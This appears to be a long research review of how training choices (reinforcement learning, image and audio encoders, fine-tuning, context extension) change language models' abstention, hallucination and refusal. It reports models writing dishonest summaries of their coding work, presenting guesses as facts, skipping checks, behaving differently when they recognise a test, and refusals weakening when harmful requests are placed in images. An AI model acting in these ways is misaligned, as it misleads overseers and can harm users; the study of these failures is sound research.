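The threshold helps only if the model has a usable estimate of *p*. If the threshold is too high, the model learns to abstain on questions it would probably answer correctly.

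Tests, like training, can reward guessing. According to a research paper cited in Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), nine of ten widely used AI tests give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks checkpoints by these scores will tend to pick ones that guess.

The same explainer describes a mechanism that Anthropic found inside one model. A circuit for "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. Sometimes the signal fired when the model recognized a name but didn't know the answer, and the model then made one up. If other models work similarly, training could weaken abstention without removing any knowledge, by making the circuit easier to switch off.

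### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (May 2025), Shi, Zhao and Song measured how this incentive affects abstention. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares the reward for each attempt with a second network's estimate of the expected reward.

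They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school-level word problems (UMWP), 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and 246 competition problems that they had made unanswerable (SUM). They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

OpenAI's o3-mini made the SUM problems by editing real ones, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. The edited version doesn't say that the numbers start from 1. Given this version, a model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That also fits, so the edited problem has no single answer.

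Abstention fell after training in all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 0.30 to 0.08 on UMWP. The models had not abstained much before training, with averages between 0 and 0.2, and training removed most of the little abstention there was.

The study's larger effect came from the fix, in which Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. In each cell below, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems.

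| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstention, unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| SUM | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| **Accuracy, answerable questions** | | | | |
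| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Most of the accuracy losses are 5 points or less. The losses on AMC 2023 are larger, but that test has only 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 10 points there even though it abstained barely more often on mathematics, so some of the drop is probably due to chance.

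The new reward also explains why the proportion of unanswerable problems matters. Let *u* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so abstaining pays when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If 1% of the training problems are unanswerable, the threshold for abstaining is too low to matter. If 10% are unanswerable and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, it should abstain whenever its chance of success is below 11%. If 50% are unanswerable, it should always abstain unless it can recognize that a problem is answerable. The experiments follow this pattern. Replacing 1% of the data with unanswerable problems barely changed abstention. Replacing 50% raised it to about 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B but cut average accuracy from about 0.55 to 0.45. Llama's accuracy fell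 from 0.36 to 0.25.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, needed far more of the new data. Its average abstention stayed around 0.15 with 10% replacement but reached 0.9 with 30%. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that a model already produces. The model almost never wrote "I don't know" about mathematics, so it was rarely rewarded for doing so. How quickly the other models learned is consistent with this, since the chat models often levelled off within 50 steps and the 7-billion-parameter base model took 100 to 150.

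Training on mathematics raised abstention on factual questions to as much as 0.99, from which Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every answerable test in the study was mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any question outside mathematics would get the same score on SelfAware. Testing the models on answerable factual questions would settle which explanation is right. The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that only 87% were correct, so training probably rewarded some abstentions on problems that had an answer.

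### The dispute over made-up answers

Most questions people ask a model have an answer, and developers' own results on such questions disagreed in early 2025. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 made up more than its predecessor o1, while DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had improved on factual questions. Two studies later that year reached conflicting conclusions about reasoning models in general.

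Li and Ng (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models and found more false answers after large-scale reasoning training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, 2025) found that the effect depends on which training stages are used. They compared twelve reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table shows the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

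| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-Z1 (9 and 32 billion parameters) | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DeepMath-Zero, DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | Four models distilled from R1, Qwen3-14B | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

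Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when similar models are compared. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled from R1 using SFT alone, and Yao and colleagues also found that such models usually got worse. The other two are QwQ-32B, which only Li and Ng tested, and R1, which both studies compared with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The scores below are percentages of correct or truthful answers.

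| Test | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common falsehoods | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HalluQA | Answer Chinese questions designed to draw out made-up answers | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | Judge which of two answers is correct | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA | Recall obscure facts | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | Recall general-knowledge facts | 76.8 | 79.0 |

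R1 was better at recalling facts but worse at resisting false claims. Long reasoning traces could explain both results, since they give a model more chances to retrieve a name or date but also to reason its way to a plausible falsehood.

The HaluEval-QA figures need caution because some are far below chance. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model 11.6%. Lack of knowledge alone would not produce scores this low. Either these models systematically chose false answers, or the scoring counted replies in the wrong format as errors. Li and Ng also found that OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, which goes against their conclusion. On HaluEval-QA, for example, o1 scored 70.2% and GPT-4o 62.6%. However, those two models differ in more than reasoning.

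Yao and colleagues' comparison has its own weaknesses. They tested released models rather than training any, so the pipelines also differ in their data and developers. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same weights with thinking on and off, which doesn't measure the effect of training. They measured only accuracy, so "I don't know" counted as a failure, just as an invented answer did. Some failures contained no answer. In DeepMath-Zero, 15 to 18% of the wrong replies kept repeating the same flawed reasoning, in some cases until they ran out of space.

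Their calibration test comes closer to measuring honesty. They asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both stages. It rose by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero and 0.073 in Qwen3-14B. These results support their view of incomplete pipelines, but only one of the tested models was trained with both stages.

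They also report that probes of the models' activations show a loss of information about uncertainty. That result is hard to accept because nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, the accuracy a probe would have if it always predicted "correct".

Li and Ng offer a theoretical explanation for made-up answers. When a model rarely succeeds, most attempts give no learning signal and a few give a large one. The variance of the update divided by the square of its mean is about (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the success rate. At a 1% success rate, this ratio is 99. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal and can stay wrong indefinitely. This explains how training can fail to correct a falsehood, but not why it would add new ones.

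Their remedy provides better evidence about the cause. It scores each sentence of the reasoning trace against reference text, giving 1 if the sentence is supported, −1 if it is contradicted and 0 otherwise, and adds the average to the usual reward for a correct answer. It also adjusts the training update for each sentence according to that sentence's score. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its MATH-500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. It also scored higher on HaluEval-QA than a version trained on the same data with only the answer reward. Reinforcement learning can improve both reasoning and truthfulness if the reward covers both.

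In their January 2026 survey, Hu and colleagues still describe the effect of complete pipelines as debated. Neither study can settle how reasoning training affects honesty, because neither separates wrong answers from abstentions on questions the model couldn't answer.

### Leading models in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, does make that separation. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This corresponds to *c* = 1 and *a* = 0, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

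The published scores make it possible to work out how two of these models got their results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all replies that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. With no penalty for errors, it would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 9 points. With a penalty of 3, it would lose by about 43 points. Which model is better depends on how much a false answer would harm the user.

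A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough either, because a model can get one by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on that version, 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

Leading models have improved greatly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model scored only slightly above 0. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the progress. But the net score also goes up when a model learns more facts, even if it guesses as readily as before. Claude Fable 5, for example, ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding made-up answers,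 according to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 report on its release.

Developers also compare models' honesty in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Later versions did not improve steadily. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers, but the increase in wrong answers was slightly larger, so its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

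Models that work as agents also have to report honestly on what they did. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's June card in which Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But problems remained in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions inside the company, which found six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The log gives no rate for these failures to compare with the 4.6%.

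Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, can also overstate how original an idea is. In a biology exercise with outside experts, Anthropic found that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated minor variations on existing work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave more honestly than it does in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its automated behaviour audits. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

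## Adding images

Developers can let a text-only chat model read images by attaching an image encoder. This changes the model's inputs and usually its weights, and either change can weaken refusals.

### Joining an encoder to a language model

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* that most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A projector, often a network of just two layers, converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the image tokens alongside the tokens of the user's question.

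Training has two stages. The projector first learns from pictures with captions, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P_\Theta\big(X_a \mid f_W(H_v)\big),$$

where *H<sub>v</sub>* is the encoder's output, *f<sub>W</sub>* the projector, *P*<sub>Θ</sub> the language model and *X<sub>a</sub>* the caption. Developers then run SFT on instructions about pictures, with the image tokens as part of the input. This stage usually changes the language model's own weights. *VILA* (2023) explains why developers don't simply leave them frozen. Freezing protects the model's abilities with text, but it aligns images with text only shallowly, whereas training aligns them in the deeper layers as well.

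Safety can therefore fail in two ways. Image tokens may push the activations into a region that text-only safety training never covered, and SFT on image instructions may overwrite refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless text can. If the language model is frozen, only the shift in activations is possible, because its answers to plain text can't change.

### The shift in activations

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, October 2024) measured this shift in three models built on Vicuna, an early open chat model. Its main test, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless, irrelevant pictures. The table gives the share of responses that were unsafe.

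| Model | Text only | Blank image | Original image | Original image, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 56.9% | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 1.5% |

The paper presents the text-only figures as those of the language model alone, but they come from the combined model with no picture in its input, so they include any effect of image training. After that training, LLaVA-1.5-7B fulfilled only 1.9% of the requests in plain text, so the training can have raised its rate on this test by at most 1.9 percentage points. Nearly all the weakening of refusals appeared when a picture was added to the input, and a blank picture had about nine-tenths the effect of a real one.

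At the last input token, activations formed separate clusters for inputs with and without pictures. The repair moves them back while the model is running:

$$h^{*} = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here *h<sub>o</sub>* is the activation for the request with its picture, *h<sub>t</sub>* for the request alone, and *h<sub>c</sub>* for the request with a meaningless picture. The difference *h<sub>t</sub>* − *h<sub>c</sub>* estimates the shift that a picture causes regardless of its content. An α of about 1 worked well, and much larger values made the answers less useful. The repaired figures in the table use a separate difference for each request, which takes extra computation. Using one average direction for the whole dataset instead left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 5.4%. The per-request repair lowered that model's score on science questions from 68.0% to 66.1%.

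Part of this success follows from the formula. If the user's picture is the meaningless one, *h<sub>o</sub>* equals *h<sub>c</sub>*, and with α = 1 the repair restores the text-only activation. Real photographs are a better test, but a model can ignore them on VLSafe without doing worse. The repair also seems to make the model more cautious than it is with text alone. On a set of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 12.7% with text only, 21.5% with pictures and 4.6% after the repair.

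Yang and colleagues trace the shift to how the projector is trained. In one LLaVA model, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. Across a handful of models, larger gaps went with higher unsafe rates (a correlation of 0.71), but with so few models this could easily be chance. They got better evidence by adding a penalty on the distance between image and text tokens to the projector's training, which cut unsafe rates by up to 16.3% without any safety data.

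The encoder layer that supplies the image tokens also matters. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the second-to-last layer. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani et al., 2025) used other layers instead, as a developer might to save computation, and paired harmful text with harmless pictures.

| Encoder layers | Unsafe rate, custom prompts | Unsafe rate, AdvBench prompts | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
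| Early (1–8) | 75.4% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Middle (9–16) | 70.0% | 53.5% | 47.3% |
| Late (17–24) | 48.5% | 51.2% | 74.1% |

The model was not trained on early-layer outputs, so the result fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs weaken refusal. But the custom set contains only ten different requests, and the judge also counted empty agreement as unsafe, such as a reply that only said the model could make a bomb. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the early-layer replies higher than the late-layer ones. Using early-layer outputs seems to make the model agree more often, but not necessarily give more useful help. Safety training with the intermediate layers' outputs lowered the average rate of unsafe replies to the custom prompts from 64.6% to 38.0%.

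### Separating the input from the training

Three tests help separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the training. The baseline for each is the original language model on plain text.

| Test | Picture in the input | Language model's weights changed | Possible cause of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, text only | No | Yes | Training |
| Combined model, blank or irrelevant picture | Yes | Yes | Either or both |
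| Frozen language model with a picture | Yes | No | Shift in activations |

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built from, using 1,800 hand-labelled replies. All three gave harmful replies more often than their original models. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 6 points above that of its original, Vicuna, on plain requests and 27.5 points above it with jailbreak prompts. The researchers attributed the increase to forgetting during image training. But they always gave the vision-language models a picture, blank or relevant, so the shift in activations that a picture causes could also explain the result.

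In *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave text-only HarmBench requests to language models and to the vision-language models built from them.

| Language model | Unsafe rate before | Vision-language model | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-OneVision | 34.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-Video | 36.0% |
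| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.5% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 11.2% |

Training on images can therefore weaken refusals even when the prompt contains no image. The amount of training doesn't explain the differences between models. Both Qwen2-VL models were trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens of mixed data, far more than the others, yet the smaller became slightly safer and the larger less safe. These are released models, so their developers may also have used different amounts of safety data.

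LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in both studies, and both image training and pictures in the prompt seem to weaken its refusals. On VLSafe, it refused nearly all text-only requests but fewer when pictures were added. HarmBench is harder, since even Vicuna fulfilled a quarter of its requests, and on that test image training had weakened refusals even without pictures in the prompt. The two studies used different judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

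Freezing the language model would isolate the shift completely. *VILA* compared freezing the language model with training it, but the aim was to improve the model's abilities. To test safety, researchers could train two models with the same image encoder and data, freeze the language model in only one, and give both the same harmful requests with and without pictures.

### When the text gives away the harm

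An image benchmark can mislead if its text already reveals the harm, because a model can then refuse without using the image. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a judge model check pairs of text and image for harm, then check the text alone. In four existing benchmarks, including VLSafe, the judge labelled fewer than 1% of all pairs harmful with the image but not without it.

A judge that ignores the images would produce the same result, but a training experiment supports the finding. Supervised fine-tuning on text-only safety data raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers on SafeBench, one of the four benchmarks, from 50.6% to 96.4%, compared with 96.6% after preference training with images. A developer who relied on this benchmark would conclude that text-only safety training is enough.

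Hu and colleagues then built a set of 2,241 image-text pairs with harmless wording. One combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with the equipment. On this set, safety training with images worked better than text-only training, though neither was sufficient.

This doesn't invalidate the VLSafe results of Liu and colleagues. A benchmark with harmful text can test whether a picture disrupts refusal of that text, but not whether a model recognises harm in the picture.

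Models usually refuse less often when some or all of a harmful request is in an image. In *MMAligner* (2026), refusal fell by an average of 31.6% in four open models when harmful requests used text and images instead of text alone. The models usually understood the requests, since 83 to 98% of the replies that weren't refusals addressed the harmful intent. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 100 requests with a safety reminder in the prompt. Moving the harmful instruction from the text into the image raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision. *SafeMT* (2025) found that every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer on text-only questions.

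A model's poor understanding of pictures can hide some of the damage that adding images does to its refusals. In *MSTS* (2025), MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe replies to 7.3% of prompts with images and 2.5% of text-only equivalents. Another 9.0% of its replies to the image prompts were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% for text. A later version that understands pictures better could give unsafe replies to some of those prompts.

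### Models trained on images from the start

A model that learns from text and images together from the start might avoid these problems, because its developers don't attach an encoder to a finished chat model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six adapted models and four that their developers describe as natively multimodal in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They used 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse as text. They also replaced each request with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the picture, so that only the picture was harmful. The table gives refusal rates.

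| Model | Type | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Harmful text, harmful image | Neutral text, harmful image | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapted | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Adapted | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Adapted | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Adapted | 97.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
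| InternVL3.5-8B | Adapted | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Adapted | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Native | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Native | 98.5% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Native | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Native | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

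Adding a blank picture made LLaVA-1.5 unsafe, but this failure has largely disappeared on these requests. A blank picture changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points in seven of the ten models, and it made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. Harmful pictures with neutral text remain a problem. The adapted models refused 68% of them on average, and the native models, which were trained on images from the start, refused 61%. Native training therefore showed no clear advantage, but four native models with rates from 10% to 93% are too few to rule one out.

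Reasoning had a large effect on refusals that text-only tests would miss. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant refused harmful text about equally often, but when a neutral question came with a harmful picture, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time and the thinking variant refused 50.8% of the time.

To find out why text matters so much, Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that drive refusal. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests and measured how much the tendency to refuse fell. In each model, they found 48 to 130 such neurons for text and at most nine for pictures. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful requests by 43 points on average, while switching off the picture neurons changed it by about 1 point. Even when only the picture was harmful, switching off the text neurons lowered refusal by 20 points. The effect on harmful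 requests ranged from 8 to 87 points, however, and in some models switching off the text neurons mainly removed the standard wording of a refusal, not the decision to refuse.

Images also let a model answer in a new way, by marking where something is in the picture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests. On one set, they refused 62.9% of requests for an answer in words but only 19.4% of requests for a location. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 93.6% and 74.1%. On another set, VisionReasoner-7B's reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but its answer marked a target in more than 99%. One possible reason is that a location doesn't begin with the words that usually open a refusal.

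### Narrow fine-tuning of vision-language agents

Developers often fine-tune a vision-language model again for a particular task. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested what happens when the new data is harmful. They trained Gemma3-4B with LoRA on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They tested it on 150 text prompts and 250 questions about everyday pictures, none of them related to the training topic. A judge scored misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies.

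The original model scored 1.4 on the picture questions. After training at LoRA rank 128 (the rank sets how many weights LoRA adds), it scored 70.7 with pictures and 41.2 with text. At rank 8, it scored 39.1 with pictures but only 1.2 with text, so a text-only test would have missed almost all the damage. The paper reports the same picture score, 39.12, for rank 8 and for a mixture with 10% harmful data, so one of the two may be a mistake.

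Pictures may not be inherently more dangerous, since all the training examples contained pictures and the picture test was therefore closer to the training format. Chat templates had a similar effect in distillation, where much of the damage appeared in the format used for training. The experiment used deliberately harmful data, so it doesn't measure the risk of an ordinary upgrade.

Two repairs helped only partly. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations lowered it to 50.4 at best.

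### Audio

Speech models similarly attach an audio encoder to a language model. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni and found that a direction separating harmful from harmless inputs in its language model also worked in the full audio model. Removing the direction reduced the preference for refusal at the first output token, which suggests that the audio model relies at least partly on refusals inherited from the language model. The experiment didn't establish how the direction affects complete replies.

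Those refusals vary in how well they survive later training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models on selected harmless speech and tested them on spoken harmful requests from AdvBench. Kimi-Audio's unsafe rate rose from 4.6% to 33.1% or 42.7%, depending on how the researchers selected the speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose only from 0.2% to 1.2%. On a second test, Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 14.2% to 19.9% with one selection method and fell to 12.1% with the other.

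Adding audio can also appear to make a model safer. In Zhu and colleagues' text-only test, the rate of harmful replies was 8.2% for an early Qwen chat model and 0% for Qwen2-Audio. But Qwen2-Audio was worse at following instructions, so some of its harmless replies may not have been refusals.

### Claims about things not in the picture

A model that reads images can also make claims about things that aren't in them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes two causes. First, the image encoder may lose details, such as a small object in a low-resolution picture, and the language model then fills in what its earlier training makes likely. Higher resolution reduced such errors in LLaVA-NeXT. Second, the model may map images to text poorly, which might link features of a medical scan to the wrong clinical concept.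 In either case, the language model may get no signal that anything is missing or wrong, so learning to abstain on text questions may not prevent these errors.

Developers can train models to decline a question when the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines whether supervised fine-tuning and preference training for this purpose teach models to use the visual evidence or just to decline more often. It therefore records the reasons models give and how often they decline when the picture does contain enough information.

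Neither work measures abstention before and after a developer adds image input to a model, but Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect abstention to decline. All three vision-language models based on Qwen2-7B became worse at following instructions, with scores falling from 58.2 to between 28.6 and 48.8. A model that follows instructions less reliably may also be less likely to say "I don't know" when a prompt tells it to.

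## Longer contexts

A model's context is all the text it processes to produce the next token, including the conversation so far and any documents. Its context window is the most text it can process at once. "Longer context" can mean that a developer has trained the model to accept a larger window, which changes its weights, or that a user has put more text into the existing window, which changes only the input. Researchers can test the first change by giving the model the same short harmful prompts before and after that training, and the second by giving one unchanged model different amounts of text.

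### Extending the window

Many language models encode word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each token's internal representation by angles that grow with its position. When the model compares two tokens, each frequency θ represents the distance *r* between them as

$$\gamma_\theta(r) = (\cos \theta r,\; \sin \theta r).$$

A model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens has never met a distance of 20,000. One solution, position interpolation, divides every frequency by a factor α. As *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) explains, this gives

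$$\gamma_{\theta/\alpha}(r) = \gamma_\theta(r/\alpha),$$

so with α = 4 the model treats a distance of 20,000 as a familiar 5,000. The cost is lower resolution, because neighbouring tokens now seem a quarter as far apart. Another method raises the RoPE base, the number that sets the frequencies. Developers usually follow either change with more training on long texts.

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes extending the model's context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens at the end of pretraining, so safety training came afterwards, as in Olmo 3. Other teams extend finished chat models. In *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens in eight hours, using about 3,500 synthetic examples. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) extended Llama-3.1-Instruct to as many as 4 million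 tokens. Both papers report that the models kept their abilities on short inputs, but good scores on ability tests don't show that the models still refuse the requests they refused before.

Extending a model's context window changes how it processes short text. In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of original and extended models on the same 8,192-token texts. In a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct extended to 262,000 tokens, changing the RoPE base alone lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.76, and training on long texts raised it only to 0.91. Models whose activations changed more generally lost more of their score on MMLU, a knowledge test. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, scores on short tasks recovered within about 32 training steps, then gradually fell with further training. Changes of this size could weaken refusals, but only if they move activations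 along the directions that control refusal.

No published study appears to have given the same short harmful prompts to a chat model before and after context extension. In the nearest comparison, *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models on an equal mix of long-document instructions and safety examples. Two of the safety sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, contain short examples. The third, also called LongSafety, attaches long documents to its examples, and a short version keeps the same questions and answers without the documents. Higher scores mean safer responses.

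| Model | Safety examples added | Short prompts (SafetyBench) | Short attack prompts (SALAD-Bench) | Long inputs (LongSafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 76.2 | 5.9 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HH-RLHF | 75.6 | 12.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 75.9 | 2.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongSafety, short version | 74.6 | 13.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongSafety | 75.7 | 33.7 | 54.5 |
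| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 59.9 | 7.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | 76.7 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 67.9 | 7.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LongSafety, short version | 75.7 | 14.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LongSafety | 75.4 | 35.7 | 63.7 |

Safety on short prompts mostly stayed stable or improved. But Llama 3.1 already had a context window of 128,000 tokens, and the training didn't extend it. Every training mixture also included safety examples, which could hide damage from the long documents. A run on the long instructions alone would have been more informative.

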